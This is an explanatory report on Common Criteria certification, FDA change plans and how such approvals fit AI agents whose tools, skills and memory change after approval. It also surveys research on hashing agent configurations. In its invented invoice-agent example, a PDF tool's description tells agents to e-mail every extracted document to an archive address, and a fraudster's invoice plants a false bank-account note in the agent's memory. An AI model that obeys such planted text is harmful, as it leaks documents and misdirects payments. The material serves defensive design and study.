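# Certifying systems that change after approval: Common Criteria, medical device change plans and AI agents

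## What a certificate claims, and why changing parts are a problem

In security certification, an independent party examines an IT product against written requirements and publishes the result for buyers who cannot examine the product themselves. The main framework is the Common Criteria, an international standard (ISO/IEC 15408). Medical devices in the United States go through a different system, in which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a manufacturer may sell a device. Both systems developed around products that stay the same after examination, and both have since added rules for products that change. AI agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks by operating other software, fit these systems less well than most products do because the software they operate can change from one day to the next.

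### Why buyers rely on certificates

Part 1 of the Common Criteria (2022) starts with owners of something worth protecting, who may have to defend their decision to expose it to a risk. They need to know that the security controls would counter the threats if they worked as described, and that they do work as described. Many owners lack the expertise or resources to judge either point and would rather not take the developer's word for it, so they order an evaluation. *SoK* (Patel, 2026), a former laboratory evaluator's study of how evaluations go wrong, gives the example of a government agency buying a firewall. The agency cannot practically audit the firewall's internals, so it relies on someone who has examined the product.

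According to the Defense Department's inspector general (DoD OIG, 2025), US policy requires every commercial IT product bought for a national security system to meet the requirements of the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which runs the Common Criteria in the United States. A vendor cannot sell to that part of the market without the certificate, which partly explains why vendors accept evaluations that, by Patel's account, routinely take months to years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

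### Who does what

The developer makes the product, writes down its security claims and assembles the evidence for them. An evaluation laboratory, which in many countries is an accredited private firm, then sets up the product using the developer's manuals, tests it, looks for vulnerabilities and records the reasons for each verdict in a technical report. A certification body (NIAP in the United States) reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. The developer's claims and a certification report are public, but the laboratory's technical report is confidential. The developer also chooses and pays the laboratory, and Patel reports a long-standing complaint from security economists that this gives laboratories a reason not to investigate too thoroughly.

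A certificate would be much less useful if every country repeated the evaluation. Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA), governments accept one another's certificates. Cyprus became the 36th participant in August 2025, according to the Common Criteria's *News and Events* page. The member list on the Common Criteria portal shows 18 countries that issue certificates, including the United States, Germany, Japan and India, and 18 that only recognise them. Britain switched from issuing certificates to only recognising them in 2019, after its National Cyber Security Centre concluded that evaluating individual products was becoming less relevant to overall security. *One year of eucc*, by the certification company atsec, reports that the European Union's old national schemes stopped issuing new certificates at the start of March 2026. A single European scheme built on the Common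 Criteria has replaced them, and all member states recognise its certificates under the European Commission's *cybersecurity certification framework*.

### Boundary, claims and levels

The *target of evaluation* is the set of software, firmware or hardware, sometimes with its manuals, that evaluators examine. It can be a whole product but is usually part of one, such as a database application without the client program that people use to reach it. Everything outside the target belongs to the *operational environment*. The standard warns against presenting an evaluation of part of a product as an evaluation of the whole.

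In the *security target*, the developer describes the target of evaluation and the security it provides. The document sets out the assets, the threats to them and assumptions about the surroundings, then derives requirements that the laboratory can check. The laboratory does not check the assumptions in the same way. If a developer declares that a company-wide directory will handle logins, for example, logins become the environment's responsibility, and the evaluators do not determine whether it handles them correctly. Patel considers each such delegation defensible on its own, but argues that enough of them leave an evaluation with little substance.

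A security target describes one product, while a *protection profile* states the security needs for a whole type of product, such as network devices or smart cards. Buyers' groups and technical communities write these profiles so that certificates within a category can be compared. The US scheme is the strictest, requiring a security target to contain exactly the requirements in its profile.

*Assurance* means the grounds for confidence that the target of evaluation meets its security requirements. Part 5 of the Common Criteria (2022) defines seven evaluation assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7. At EAL1, the laboratory tests the product against its specification and searches public sources for known weaknesses, which it can do without the developer's help. From EAL2 upwards, the developer must provide design information and test results, and the laboratory must show that the product resists attackers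 with basic means. At EAL4, the laboratory also studies part of the source code or hardware design. This is the highest level that a developer is likely to reach economically with an existing product line. EAL7 requires formal, mathematical descriptions of the design and in practice suits only products with a narrow security function.

A higher level therefore means that evaluators examined the product more thoroughly, not that it gives more protection, since even a modest claim can be examined very thoroughly. According to the Common Criteria's *Certified Products* page, other countries recognize a certificate at EAL3 or above only as EAL2, unless the product follows a protection profile developed internationally for cross-border recognition. The United States has dropped the levels and relies on its profiles.

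These definitions come from the 2022 edition. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026) replaced the ISO version of Part 1 in May 2026. It updates terminology, corrects mistakes and makes some fixes to the rules on conformance and modular profiles.

### What the certificate amounts to

A certificate means only that an accredited laboratory examined one version of a product, in one *evaluated configuration* of settings and surroundings, against the security target its developer wrote, and that a certification body reviewed the work. The certificate does not cover features outside the boundary, other configurations or the next version of the software. It also does not mean that the product has no vulnerabilities.

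Buyers tend to read more into a certificate than it claims. Zorz (2026), in *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it*, interviews Mariia Bakhtina, a research specialist at Masaryk University whose group analyses certification documents in bulk. Bakhtina says most people take "certified" to mean that a product meets all the criteria it should, when it means that the product meets the criteria the vendor claimed. Her group also matched publicly known vulnerabilities to certified products and found in 2024 that, excluding smart cards, roughly six in ten of the vulnerabilities became public after the certification date. Some of these flaws may have been in the product all along, so the figure does not measure how much damage later changes do. It also gives no rate of flaws per product. But a buyer who reads only the certification documents will miss most of the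 known vulnerabilities in that sample, even if the product never changes.

A certificate stays on the international list of certified products for five years, which is a long time for most software, and then moves to an archive. The period is the same however much the product changes. If a developer rewrites half of a product in the first month, the entry for the original version still stays on the list for five years.

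### How a medical device reaches the US market

A Common Criteria certificate is optional unless a buyer or a law requires one, but manufacturers need the FDA's permission before selling most medical devices that pose more than minimal risk. The FDA's own staff review the manufacturer's evidence, without the intermediary evaluation laboratory that Common Criteria uses.

The FDA reviews medical devices through three main routes. Most devices that need a review take the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market, and the FDA *clears* it. If no suitable predecessor exists and the risk is low to moderate, the manufacturer can request a *De Novo* classification. If the FDA grants the request, the device starts a new category, and later devices can cite it as their predecessor. The highest-risk devices, such as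 implanted pacemakers, need *premarket approval*, which requires scientific evidence that the device itself is safe and effective.

All three decisions concern the device that the manufacturer described in the application. If the manufacturer later changes it in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, the evidence behind the decision may no longer apply. The maker of a cleared device then normally has to file a new 510(k) before selling the changed version, and the maker of an approved one has to file a supplement. For smaller changes, the manufacturer only has to keep a record in its files, and it initially judges for itself whether a change needs a filing. Filing a new application for each significant change is a heavy burden for makers of AI software, who may want to retrain it often. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change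 Control Plan* (2025), manufacturers on all three routes can reduce this burden by submitting a plan for future changes, which the agency reviews together with the device.

### What an agent consists of

An agent is built around a *model*, a neural network that takes in text (and often images) and produces text. The model cannot open a file or send a message by itself. It does so through the *harness*, the ordinary software around it. The harness assembles the model's input, starting with the *system prompt*, which contains standing instructions from whoever deploys the agent. It then adds the user's request and a description of each *tool*, a function or service that the agent can call, such as a database search. When the model produces a request to use a tool, the harness carries out the call, appends the result to the input and runs the model again. This repeats until the task is done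 or the harness stops it.

Many agents also have *skills* and *memory*. A skill is a package of instructions, sometimes with code, for a particular task. The harness loads it when the task comes up. Memory consists of notes that the agent stores in one session and reads in another. An agent can therefore behave differently in June than in May because its notes have grown, even though nobody has changed the model.

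A toolset is *open* if it can grow or change after someone has approved the agent. An administrator can connect another tool, a supplier can alter the service behind an existing tool without changing its name, and some agents can find and install skills on their own. In a conventional program, a new component does nothing until a programmer writes code that calls it. With an agent, the description of a new tool or the text of a new skill goes straight into the input the model uses to choose its next action, so it may affect how the agent uses the tools it already had.

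Existing evaluation methods fit such a system badly even without considering its toolset. Patel lists continuously delivered software among the unsolved problems of the Common Criteria, because a build that took months to evaluate is out of date by the time the certificate appears. Machine-learning components add another difficulty. A typical requirement in a protection profile lists permitted encryption methods or key sizes for the evaluator to check one by one, but nobody can write such a list for behaviour that a model has learned.

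### An invoice agent

In an invented example, a mid-sized company uses an agent to process supplier invoices. The agent has one model version, one system prompt and eight tools. Five of the tools only gather information: they read the invoice mailbox, extract text from PDFs, look up suppliers, fetch purchase orders and search the ledger for duplicates. The other three let the agent act by entering invoices in the ledger, sending e-mails and submitting payments to the bank. An outside vendor runs the PDF service, the bank runs the payment service, and the company runs the rest. The agent may also install skills from a public registry that anyone can contribute to.

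The company tests the agent thoroughly and approves it on 1 March. Ten days later an invoice arrives in an unfamiliar foreign format, and the agent installs a skill to read it. The week after that, the supplier of the PDF service deploys a new version without telling anybody. On 1 April the model version, the system prompt and the names of the eight tools are the same as they were on 1 March.

Suppose the company had wanted a certificate for this agent and had to define the target of evaluation. If the target included everything, even the tools, the first new skill would take the agent outside what the laboratory examined. If it included only the model, the system prompt and the harness, the certified part would stay the same for longer, but the certificate would rest on assumptions about the components that read strangers' documents and move money. Even the narrower target could count as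 changed without being modified, because under the CCRA's *Assurance Continuity* (2021), the shared rules for certified products that change, the same version of a product in a new operational environment can count as a changed product.

It would be odd to treat everything the company learned on 1 March as worthless because of one new skill, or to carry on as if the tests had covered that skill. What can anyone infer about the system that runs next month from an approval given today?

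## The evaluated configuration and what happens when a product leaves it

A Common Criteria approval supports conclusions about a system only while the system stays in its evaluated configuration. Part 1 of the Common Criteria does not define this term, but in practice three documents specify the configuration. Atsec's *Developer intro to CC* (2024) explains that the security target describes the configuration, or configurations, for which the evaluation is valid. The developer's guidance gives administrators the steps for reaching that configuration, and the certification report records what the laboratory tested.

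Suppose a laboratory evaluates version 7.2.1 of a firewall. The developer's guide tells the administrator to switch off remote management, and the security target assumes that the firewall is in a locked room. The requirements come from a protection profile for network devices. A change to the version, settings or surroundings can mean that the certificate no longer covers the product.

Changing a few lines of code is enough to make a product differ from the evaluated version. Settings matter because they determine which parts of the product an attacker can reach. If an administrator turns a firewall's remote management back on, it exposes an interface that the laboratory may never have tried to attack.

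A product's certification claim depends on its surroundings because of how the standard defines a vulnerability. A weakness counts as *exploitable* only if an attacker could use it in the operational environment that the security target describes. It is *residual* if using it would take a more capable attacker than that environment anticipates. A flaw that requires opening the case might therefore not count as exploitable when the firewall is in a locked room. If the company moves the firewall to a shop counter, the same flaw may become exploitable even though the product hasn't changed.

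The requirements also limit the claim. The standard cautions that an evaluation is meaningful only in relation to the properties the evaluators assessed and the methods they used. It leaves the decision to run a product in its full setting, including the people and the building, to a separate process called *accreditation*.

### What a European certification report must record

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025), in force since late December 2025, requires certification reports under the European scheme to list every component included in the evaluation, with its version number, and to give the settings and configuration that the laboratory used for testing and vulnerability analysis. A buyer needs these details to compare an installation with the tested one. The report must also state the assumptions about installation, hardware and surroundings, and describe any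 threats that the product does not counter if a potential user would need to know about them.

The certification body must identify the developer's security guidance and configuration list by date and version, so that someone else could reproduce the evaluation. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, must publish each certificate's security target in English. Buyers can learn from these documents what the laboratory examined, but they have to check for themselves whether their own copy is in the same state.

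### Functions that nobody examined

Patel describes evaluations whose boundary leaves out functions that customers rely on. Some of these boundaries come from consultants looking for the smallest claim that will pass. With a wide boundary, the developer must supply design evidence and test access for everything inside it, including other companies' libraries, and the evaluation stalls when nobody can provide that evidence or access. Developers sometimes discover this late. The revision history of a security target for Red Hat's JBoss application server lists requirements removed in one revision and components added in a later one.

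The configuration that is evaluated can be far from the way a product is ordinarily used. In *Certification and Evaluation*, Anderson and Fuloria note that Microsoft had Windows NT evaluated for diskless workstations, which were useful for little more than connecting to a server. In *sec-certs*, Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) describe a certified network camera whose evaluation treated the network connection as always trusted. The justification in the certification report was that attackers had no chance of connecting a malicious device to the local network. The laboratory therefore probably never tested the connection, which an outsider would try first.

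The IBM 4758, a card that banks installed in their computers to guard encryption keys, was the first product to reach the highest level of FIPS 140, a related US standard for cryptographic equipment. Tamper-detecting mesh, epoxy, temperature sensors and X-ray detectors protected the card against physical attack. But the evaluation did not include the key-management program that ran on the card and enforced the rules that banks cared about.

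*How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) explains how an attacker could defeat that program. The card encrypted valuable keys under 112-bit keys, each made of two 56-bit halves. For compatibility it also supported single 56-bit keys, which an attacker could find by trying every possibility. The program therefore refused to export a 112-bit key encrypted under a 56-bit one, but it did not check that the two halves of a 112-bit key belonged together. An attacker could have the card generate two 56-bit keys, find both by brute force (two days' work in 2001) and join them into a 112-bit key. The card would then export the bank's other keys encrypted under that key, and the attacker could decrypt them all.

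None of the physical defences was involved, and the certificate's claims about them may all have been true. According to Anderson and Fuloria, most of IBM's customers had not realised that the certification covered only the hardware.

### Instructions that do not lead to the tested state

Even with a sensible boundary, a customer has to get the product into the evaluated configuration, usually with only the developer's guide to follow. Patel reports guides with steps missing or in the wrong order, and guides that refer to a menu the developer renamed two firmware versions earlier. Evaluators sometimes have to reset a device to its factory settings and start again, even though they have the security target and the test plan, so an administrator without those documents is unlikely to do better.

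Some settings are also lost when the device restarts unless the administrator saves them. If the guide omits that step, the device leaves the tested state at the first reboot while appearing to work normally. The instructions are often in a special Common Criteria supplement, so people who configure the product from the ordinary manual can run it for years without learning that the supplement exists.

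In this part of the study, Patel relies heavily on personal experience at one American laboratory between 2019 and 2021, mostly with network and server products. The study is qualitative, and Patel makes no claim about how often any of these failures occurs. For boundaries and what happens after certification, Patel relies mainly on published documents, which readers can check.

In 1970, long before the Common Criteria, a US Defense Department task force under Willis Ware proposed certifying a system's design and its installation separately. *Design certification* would establish that a type of system had working safeguards. *Installation certification* would then confirm that the safeguards were present and operating at a particular site, and that the site's procedures supported them. The task force also wanted periodic recertification. Murdoch and colleagues classify the Common Criteria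 as design certification only, which leaves customers to do the equivalent of installation certification themselves, often with much less rigour.

### Drift and the patch dilemma

A product rarely stays in its evaluated configuration. An administrator might enable an outdated encryption method so that an old client program can connect, or change a setting to trace a fault and forget to change it back. Each change may be reasonable, and no warning appears when one takes the product outside the evaluated configuration. Patel calls this *drift* and argues that nobody has the job of watching for it, because organisations treat certification as a matter for the purchasing department. Some vendors supply a tool that checks whether a product is still in its certified configuration.

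The developer also causes drift by releasing new versions, and even a careful customer cannot avoid this problem. Suppose researchers publish a serious flaw in version 7.2.1 of the firewall, and the developer releases 7.2.2 to fix it. An operator who installs the patch fixes the flaw but no longer runs the certified version. If the operator declines the patch, they can still show an auditor a valid certificate, but anyone with the published details can attack the firewall.

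On security grounds alone, this choice is usually easy. An operator who leaves the certified version loses evidence about the product, but that loss does not make the product weaker. The evidence still matters, because a patch can introduce a new flaw or disturb a function that the laboratory tested. Until somebody examines 7.2.2, the operator has only the developer's assurance that it does neither. An operator who is required by contract to use a certified product also risks breaching that contract by patching.

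The developer can apply to have the certificate extended to the new version, but Patel observes that certification schemes work more slowly than attackers do. In the meantime, some customers run patched products without a valid certificate, and others run certified products with a known vulnerability. The European Commission's regulation lists fixing an exploitable vulnerability as an example of a major change, which should go through re-evaluation, while an editorial correction is a minor change and does not need it. Security fixes of this kind therefore ordinarily go through the slower procedure, although the scheme also provides for assessing a developer's patch management.

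The European rule is based on the reasoning that a bug fix can have unpredictable effects well beyond the fault it corrects. This is plausible, since updates sometimes break working systems. However, the scheme requires new evidence when waiting for it is most dangerous.

### Known flaws in certified products

Janovsky and colleagues tried to measure how often certified products turn out to have known flaws. Their study is the source of the figure Bakhtina quoted, that roughly six in ten vulnerabilities became public after certification. They collected the records of 1,631 active and 3,725 archived certificates from the Common Criteria portal. Their software compared each certificate's title with product names in the US National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue of flaws. The vendor had to be identical and the main version numbers had to agree, but the rest of the name only had to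 be similar. Two of the researchers then manually checked the matches for a random sample of 100 matched certificates and judged 89% of them correct.

Excluding smart cards, they found at least one known vulnerability for 88 active and 274 archived certificates. These products had 3,114 vulnerabilities in total, and the most common kinds, such as buffer overflows and poor input checking, were much the same as in open-source software. These certificate counts are probably too low, because their software found a matching product name for only 684 certificates, 13% of the total. A certificate without a match may belong to a product with no flaws or to one that the database lists under another name.

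In another respect, the study overcounts flaws because it treats every part of a product as inside the target of evaluation, including code that no laboratory undertook to examine. The researchers argue that this generally matches what users expect a certificate to cover. That seems fair for measuring how buyers fare, but it makes the figures a poor measure of how well laboratories work.

About 41% of the vulnerabilities were public before the certification date, but this does not necessarily mean that the laboratories missed them. A developer may have patched the certified version without changing the main version number that the software compared. The public documents do not list which patches a certified product includes, so neither the researchers nor a buyer can tell a repaired product from one whose flaw the laboratory overlooked.

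Products evaluated more strictly tend to have less severe vulnerabilities. The researchers found a rank correlation of −0.28 between a product's evaluation assurance level and the average severity of its vulnerabilities, on a scale from −1 to 1 where zero means no consistent relation. The correlation with the number of vulnerabilities was −0.02, too weak to distinguish from chance. The result is consistent with thorough examination removing the worst mistakes but does not establish that it does, since products certified at high levels may also be simpler or have narrower boundaries.

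Janovsky and colleagues also studied how developers handled flaws in certified products. They read 25 maintenance updates, the public notices that extend a certificate to a slightly changed product, each issued after a vulnerability was disclosed. In one case, the developer revised the guidance to ensure that a vulnerable feature stayed switched off, which suggests that the feature was still in the product. Another update arrived three years after certification and fixed three flaws that had been public before it. Several developers argued that a flaw lay outside the target of evaluation and gave their reasons only in a confidential report.

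Such updates are rare. sec-certs' *Vulnerability analysis*, the project's published code and notes, reports only about 40 certificates with both a known vulnerability and a maintenance update. The other developers may well have released patches, but if they did not have the certificate extended, their customers had to choose between the patch and the certified version.

Smart cards and their chips make up 32.8% of certificates, according to the project's Common Criteria statistics page. The researchers left them out of the vulnerability counts because their makers seldom report flaws to the public database, where only two vulnerabilities matched certified cards. One was ROCA, a fault in how chips made by Infineon generated encryption keys. It allowed attackers to work out the secret key from the public one. The software linked 16 certificates to ROCA directly and found 119 more that referred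 to those 16.

Estonia's identity cards contained the fault. In June 2017 an Austrian company sent EU governments a warning that named two affected products and mentioned a weakness in a cryptographic library. The Estonian cards used a different certified chip with the same library, but the warning did not make the connection clear. The Estonian government learned of the danger only in early September, shortly before local elections in which people could vote online with the cards.

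The group later studied these connections between products. Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the analysis of references among Common Criteria certified products*, identify a dozen certified components on which at least 10% of the certified ecosystem relies. Matyas and Svenda (2026), in *sec-certs*, report that ten products, mostly microcontrollers, are inside 16% of all active certified smart cards. They estimate that a flaw in the cryptography of a widely used component would spread to about 70% of the products that depend on it. A product can therefore remain in its evaluated configuration and still become unsafe when someone discovers a flaw in a part that its developer did not make. The version list in the European reports lets an owner check whether a newly discovered flaw concerns a component they have.

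### Who pays the laboratory

Some critics blame the examiners' incentives. Anderson and Fuloria (2009) begin with economist George Akerlof's model of a used-car market. A town has 50 good cars worth $2,000 each and 50 bad ones worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which is which. Owners of good cars will not sell at the average price of $1,500, so the price falls towards $1,000 and almost every car on the market is bad. Buyers of security products are in a similar position, and a certificate can help them only if a good vendor can get it more cheaply than a bad one can.

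That condition can fail. Anderson and Fuloria cite a 2006 study by Ben Edelman, who found that websites with a particular privacy seal were more than twice as likely to be malicious as websites chosen at random. Dishonest operators evidently found it cheaper to buy the seal than to reform.

Because Common Criteria vendors choose and pay their laboratories, they can look for one that asks fewer questions or finishes sooner. The certification body's review guards against this, and a laboratory with persistently poor standards can lose its licence. But as of 2012 Murdoch and colleagues knew of no laboratory that had lost its licence, and laboratories with high standards complained that they lost business by being strict.

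Their best-known example is the Ingenico i3300, a payment terminal that was supposed to resist devices for capturing customers' PINs. A criminal could cut a small hole in the case and hook a paperclip onto a wire that carried the PINs unencrypted. Murdoch and colleagues found that the terminal was never certified, although Patel says it was. A licensed laboratory had evaluated it for a British banking association, but no certification body had reviewed the work, and the researchers could not obtain the report or the laboratory's name. The case is therefore good evidence for public reports and government review, but weaker evidence against certificates that have had both.

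It is unclear whether another arrangement would do better. In the United States, the National Security Agency used to evaluate products itself, which removed the vendor's influence over the examiner. Anderson and Fuloria note that these evaluations often took two or three years and that certified products lagged well behind the rest of the market. For industrial control systems, they suggest that plant owners should drive certification, because owners bear the losses when a system fails and know which tests to ask for. Both papers argue convincingly that the incentive exists, but neither compares the results of vendor-paid laboratories with those of any other kind, so the size of the incentive remains unknown.

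### The case for a narrow claim that buyers can check

Certificates that cover more would help prevent these failures only if someone could produce evidence for everything they claim. IBM's hardware certificate was useful for what it covered. The harm came from customers believing that it covered more. A bank that understood the certificate's limits could have had the key-management software examined separately.

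A narrow claim is useful if it covers the function the buyer depends on and the buyer can check that the product still matches it. The camera's evaluation did not cover that function, and a firewall whose settings have drifted no longer matches its claim, however good the original evaluation was. Janovsky and colleagues recommend clearer boundaries, public reasons for treating a vulnerability as out of scope, and tests that outsiders can repeat. Patel suggests publishing the evaluated configuration in machine-readable form, but doubts that purchasing departments would use the extra detail. That doubt seems justified, given how few of IBM's customers knew what they had bought, but software can compare an installation with a published list without anyone having to read it.

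A claim that the invoice agent "processes invoices securely" would depend on the outside PDF service and on every skill in a public registry, and no laboratory could gather evidence about all of those. A laboratory could test a much smaller claim, that one version of the harness, with one particular setting, does not submit a payment above €5,000 until a named employee has approved it. The company could check the version and the setting every morning. This claim would leave out a good deal, including the possibility that the agent misdescribes a forged invoice and the employee approves it. It would also hold only if no skill could alter the harness or its settings, and on 11 March the agent installed a skill that nobody had examined.

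## Recording an agent's configuration and detecting that it has changed

A morning check of the harness version and one setting supports a claim about one payment limit. A claim about the whole agent would require recording at least seven things, and the company that holds the certificate controls only some of them.

| Part | Who can change it | Would the company notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The provider, if the company rents the model | Yes, if the version name changes; probably not, if something else runs under the same name |
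| System prompt | The company | Yes, if it keeps a record of versions |
| Harness | Its developer, through updates; the company, through settings | Usually, unless updates install themselves |
| Tools | The company, for its own; outside operators, for the PDF and payment services | For its own, yes; for outside services, only if the operator announces the change or the results look wrong |
| Skills | Their authors, and the agent when it installs one | Only if the harness logs installations and updates |
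| Permissions | The company, and whoever runs each service | For its own settings, yes; the bank could widen an access right without telling anyone |
| Memory | The agent and, indirectly, anyone whose text it reads | Only if somebody reads the notes |

On 1 March the company could fill in every row with what it can see, so the invoice agent has a configuration that a laboratory could test. Keeping that configuration fixed is harder, because the agent changes its own memory in normal use and the company cannot inspect the rented model or the PDF service to check whether they have changed.

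### How often outside tools change

Many agents reach outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. Suppliers publish MCP servers, each offering one or more tools, and can list them in a public registry. For *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) downloaded the whole registry in August 2026 and found 21,643 servers, of which 8,900 had more than one published version. Of these, 51.1% had changed their advertised description, software packages or network addresses. In 40.6% of cases at least one change was silent, meaning the names stayed the same while the text or the destination behind them changed.

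The most worrying group is the 370 servers that kept their registry name but moved to a different host. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine migrations, but neither the registry nor a program that already uses one of these servers can distinguish a migration from a takeover.

*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) followed the registry for 89 days and found less change. Only 8.6% of servers had their descriptions rewritten, and the most active 5% produced 61% of the changes, according to the summary in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026). The gap between the two studies is smaller than it looks, because Kraishan's 3,242 servers with rewritten descriptions are about 15% of the whole registry and were counted over eleven months instead of three. Bharti recommends tying each approval to the exact text that the reviewer saw and rechecking all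 servers at intervals, because a schedule based on past changes misses too many other servers.

Both studies measure what suppliers write in the registry, which does not store tool definitions. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) covers the tools themselves and reports that developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and deprecated another 22.1% by the latest server versions. *MCP-38* (2026), a threat catalogue from March, reports that MCP clients did not alert users when a tool's definition changed.

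### A certificate tied to a list of tools

*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) proposes catching such changes by making an agent's access rights depend on a list of its tools. Ordinary credentials identify the agent but not what it can do. If an agent approved for writing and testing code adds a web browser from a plugin marketplace, its credentials still work.

Zhou's method uses a *cryptographic hash*, a calculation that turns a file of any length into a short string. The same file always gives the same string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file that gives it too. Whoever approves the agent compiles a manifest with four items for each tool: an identifier, a version, a hash and the tool's permissions. For an open-source tool, the hash comes from the source code. For a closed-source tool, whose code the company cannot see, it comes from the public configuration,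 which consists of the name, the version and a schema of the interface. Software then puts all the entries into a standard order and format and hashes the complete list:

manifest hash = SHA-256(standard form of all entries)

SHA-256 is a widely used hash function. The resulting hash goes into a *capability-bound certificate*, a digitally signed file like those websites use to prove their identity. It is unrelated to a Common Criteria certificate. The file also records the model's provider, name and version, sets limits on what the agent may access and delegate, and has an expiry date.

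When the agent requests access to something, such as the company's bank credentials, a program called the verifier makes four checks. It confirms that the signatures lead back to an issuer it trusts. It recomputes the manifest hash from the agent's current tools and compares it with the hash in the certificate. It then confirms that the request is within the agent's limits and that nobody has revoked the certificate. If any check fails, the verifier denies access until an authorised person or organisation approves the new list of tools and issues a new certificate.

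The certificate has no field for the system prompt or the harness code, and Zhou deliberately leaves out memory. Zhou argues that tools determine which actions are possible, while memory and conversation determine which of them the agent chooses. Tools change rarely enough for a person to approve each change, but memory changes with every task.

### What the experiments showed

Zhou tested the system on a research assistant with five cooperating agents, which called Anthropic's Claude models. In 90 undisturbed runs with 630 tool calls, the checks raised no false alarms. The checks and a tamper-evident log together added about 10 milliseconds to runs that took about a minute. Hashing a manifest of 100 tools took 52 microseconds, so a verifier could easily repeat the comparison at every tool call.

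Zhou then staged seven attacks on the assistant, and the system detected all of them. The certificate checks caught five, including one in which an agent acquired an extra tool and another in which a tool's code was replaced with malicious code. The log exposed a sixth, an attempt to alter past records. In the seventh, an agent with a valid certificate returned an attacker's text instead of its model's output, which Zhou detected by running the model again on the same input. A standard login system (OAuth) and a standard activity log (OpenTelemetry) detected none of the seven, though neither is designed to detect such changes.

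The experiments are good evidence that the mechanism works as designed and adds little overhead, but weaker evidence about how it would handle changes that somebody else might make. Zhou chose the seven attacks, and the five that the certificate caught all conflicted with something it records. In one of them, the certificate listed Claude Sonnet 4 but the agent was using Claude Haiku 4.5, so comparing the names was enough. None of the seven involved a remote service that changed while its public description stayed the same.

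### Adding the prompt, the memory and a status check

In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a survey published in September, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) suggest checking more of the agent's configuration. An agent's credentials would depend on a hash of the system prompt, the model identifier, a digest of the tool inventory and the state of the memory, and a change to any of these would invalidate the credentials. They compare this to *measured boot*, in which a computer hashes each piece of software during startup so that others can check what it is running. They present the idea as a direction for research, without an implementation. They also point out that an agent's configuration includes ordinary language, and that somebody must find a meaningful way to hash it. Adding a comma to a system prompt gives a completely different hash, though the agent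 will probably behave as before.

The system prompt is easy to check because the company writes it and seldom needs to change it. *Recursive Governance* (2026), a framework for financial institutions, recommends comparing the hash of the registered prompt with that of the running one every time someone invokes the agent, and suspending the agent if they differ. A hash alone does not help anyone work out what happened, so *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) proposes a manifest with separate fields for tools, memory, approval rules and the model, which lets software identify which field changed.

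Memory is the difficult part. If the invoice agent makes a note every day, credentials that depend on its memory will lapse every day, and the employee who renews them will soon stop reading the notes. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes a manifest with an optional field for the agent's initial memory. Recording only the initial memory avoids daily renewals but leaves out everything the agent has written since its approval. A company could instead split the memory, keeping supplier bank details in a store that only a named employee can edit and hashing only that store. The agent would keep its other notes elsewhere and never take payment details from them. This would work only if the harness enforced the rule, because the agent might not follow an instruction in the prompt.

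Patel wants conventional products to have a command that administrators can run to check whether the device is currently in its evaluated configuration. Patel considers this the most valuable design change vendors could make and sees no technical obstacle, since cryptographic modules have had indicators for their approved mode for years. A harness could offer the same command by comparing the agent's current parts with the manifest.

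This check is weak because the product reports on itself. If the skill that the agent installed on 11 March can alter the harness, it can also alter what the product reports. Zhou's scheme has a similar problem, because the verifier needs a current list of tools and a compromised harness could send it the list from 1 March. The company would do better to run the check on a separate machine through which all tool calls pass. That machine could compare the tools in use with the manifest, although it could not detect what the agent had written in its memory.

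### Four changes to the invoice agent

Suppose the company introduced Zhou's scheme when it approved the agent on 1 March. In April an administrator connects a ninth tool, a currency converter. The manifest hash no longer matches, and the agent cannot reach the bank until somebody approves the new list. The skill from 11 March would have had the same effect if the company includes skills in the manifest.

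Next, the PDF vendor adds a sentence to its tool's description, advising agents to e-mail a copy of every extracted document to an archive address. The service works as before, but the model reads the description and may follow this advice, since the agent can send e-mails. The check catches this edit if the company hashed the full text of the description. Zhou's list for closed-source tools includes the name, version and interface schema but does not mention free text separately, so the company would have to make sure its own manifest includes it.

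The vendor's unannounced update in March is harder to catch. Suppose the new version reads account numbers from a PDF's hidden text layer instead of the visible page. A fraudster can now send an invoice that looks right to a person but directs the payment to a different account. The tool's name, version and interface are the same, so the hash matches and the agent keeps its access to the bank. The vendor need not be dishonest and may even consider the update an improvement. Zhou acknowledges this gap, which also exists for closed-source models because a provider can change the implementation without changing the public description.

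The check also misses a change in memory. An invoice arrives with a line, planted by a fraudster, stating that the supplier has moved to a new bank account, and the agent saves this as a note. When a genuine invoice from the same supplier arrives weeks later, in May, the agent consults its notes and pays the fraudster's account. The tools, model and prompt are the same as on 1 March, and no hash in Zhou's certificate has changed. Surapani and colleagues cite research by Patlan and others showing that agents can be more vulnerable to planted memories than to malicious text in the current input, because they treat the memory as established context.

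### Signed builds and pinned versions

One proposed answer to the PDF problem is for vendors to sign their software. A signature lets anyone who downloads a release check that it came from the developer and that nobody has altered it since. Kraishan reports that signing and proof of origin are still largely absent from the MCP ecosystem, so adopting them would be an improvement for tools that the company runs on its own machines.

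It would do much less for the PDF service. The company receives the service's answers but not the program that produces them, so it cannot check the program's signature. Some processors have *trusted execution environments*, which can provide evidence of what code they are running, but Zhou notes that most hosted model services do not offer this. Even if the PDF vendor did, its March update would carry a valid signature. The company would, however, learn that the program had changed, which it does not learn now.

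Another reply is *pinning*, which means requesting one fixed version of a tool or model instead of the latest. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ProbeID*. They pinned the versions of 59 tools on 16 published MCP servers and sent the same requests eleven times over eleven weeks. The responses of seven tools changed beyond their normal variation, though three of these were weather tools with new content to report. A tool that recommends Amazon cloud documentation drifted until, by day 55, its answers no longer resembled the original ones at all, although its recorded version had not changed.

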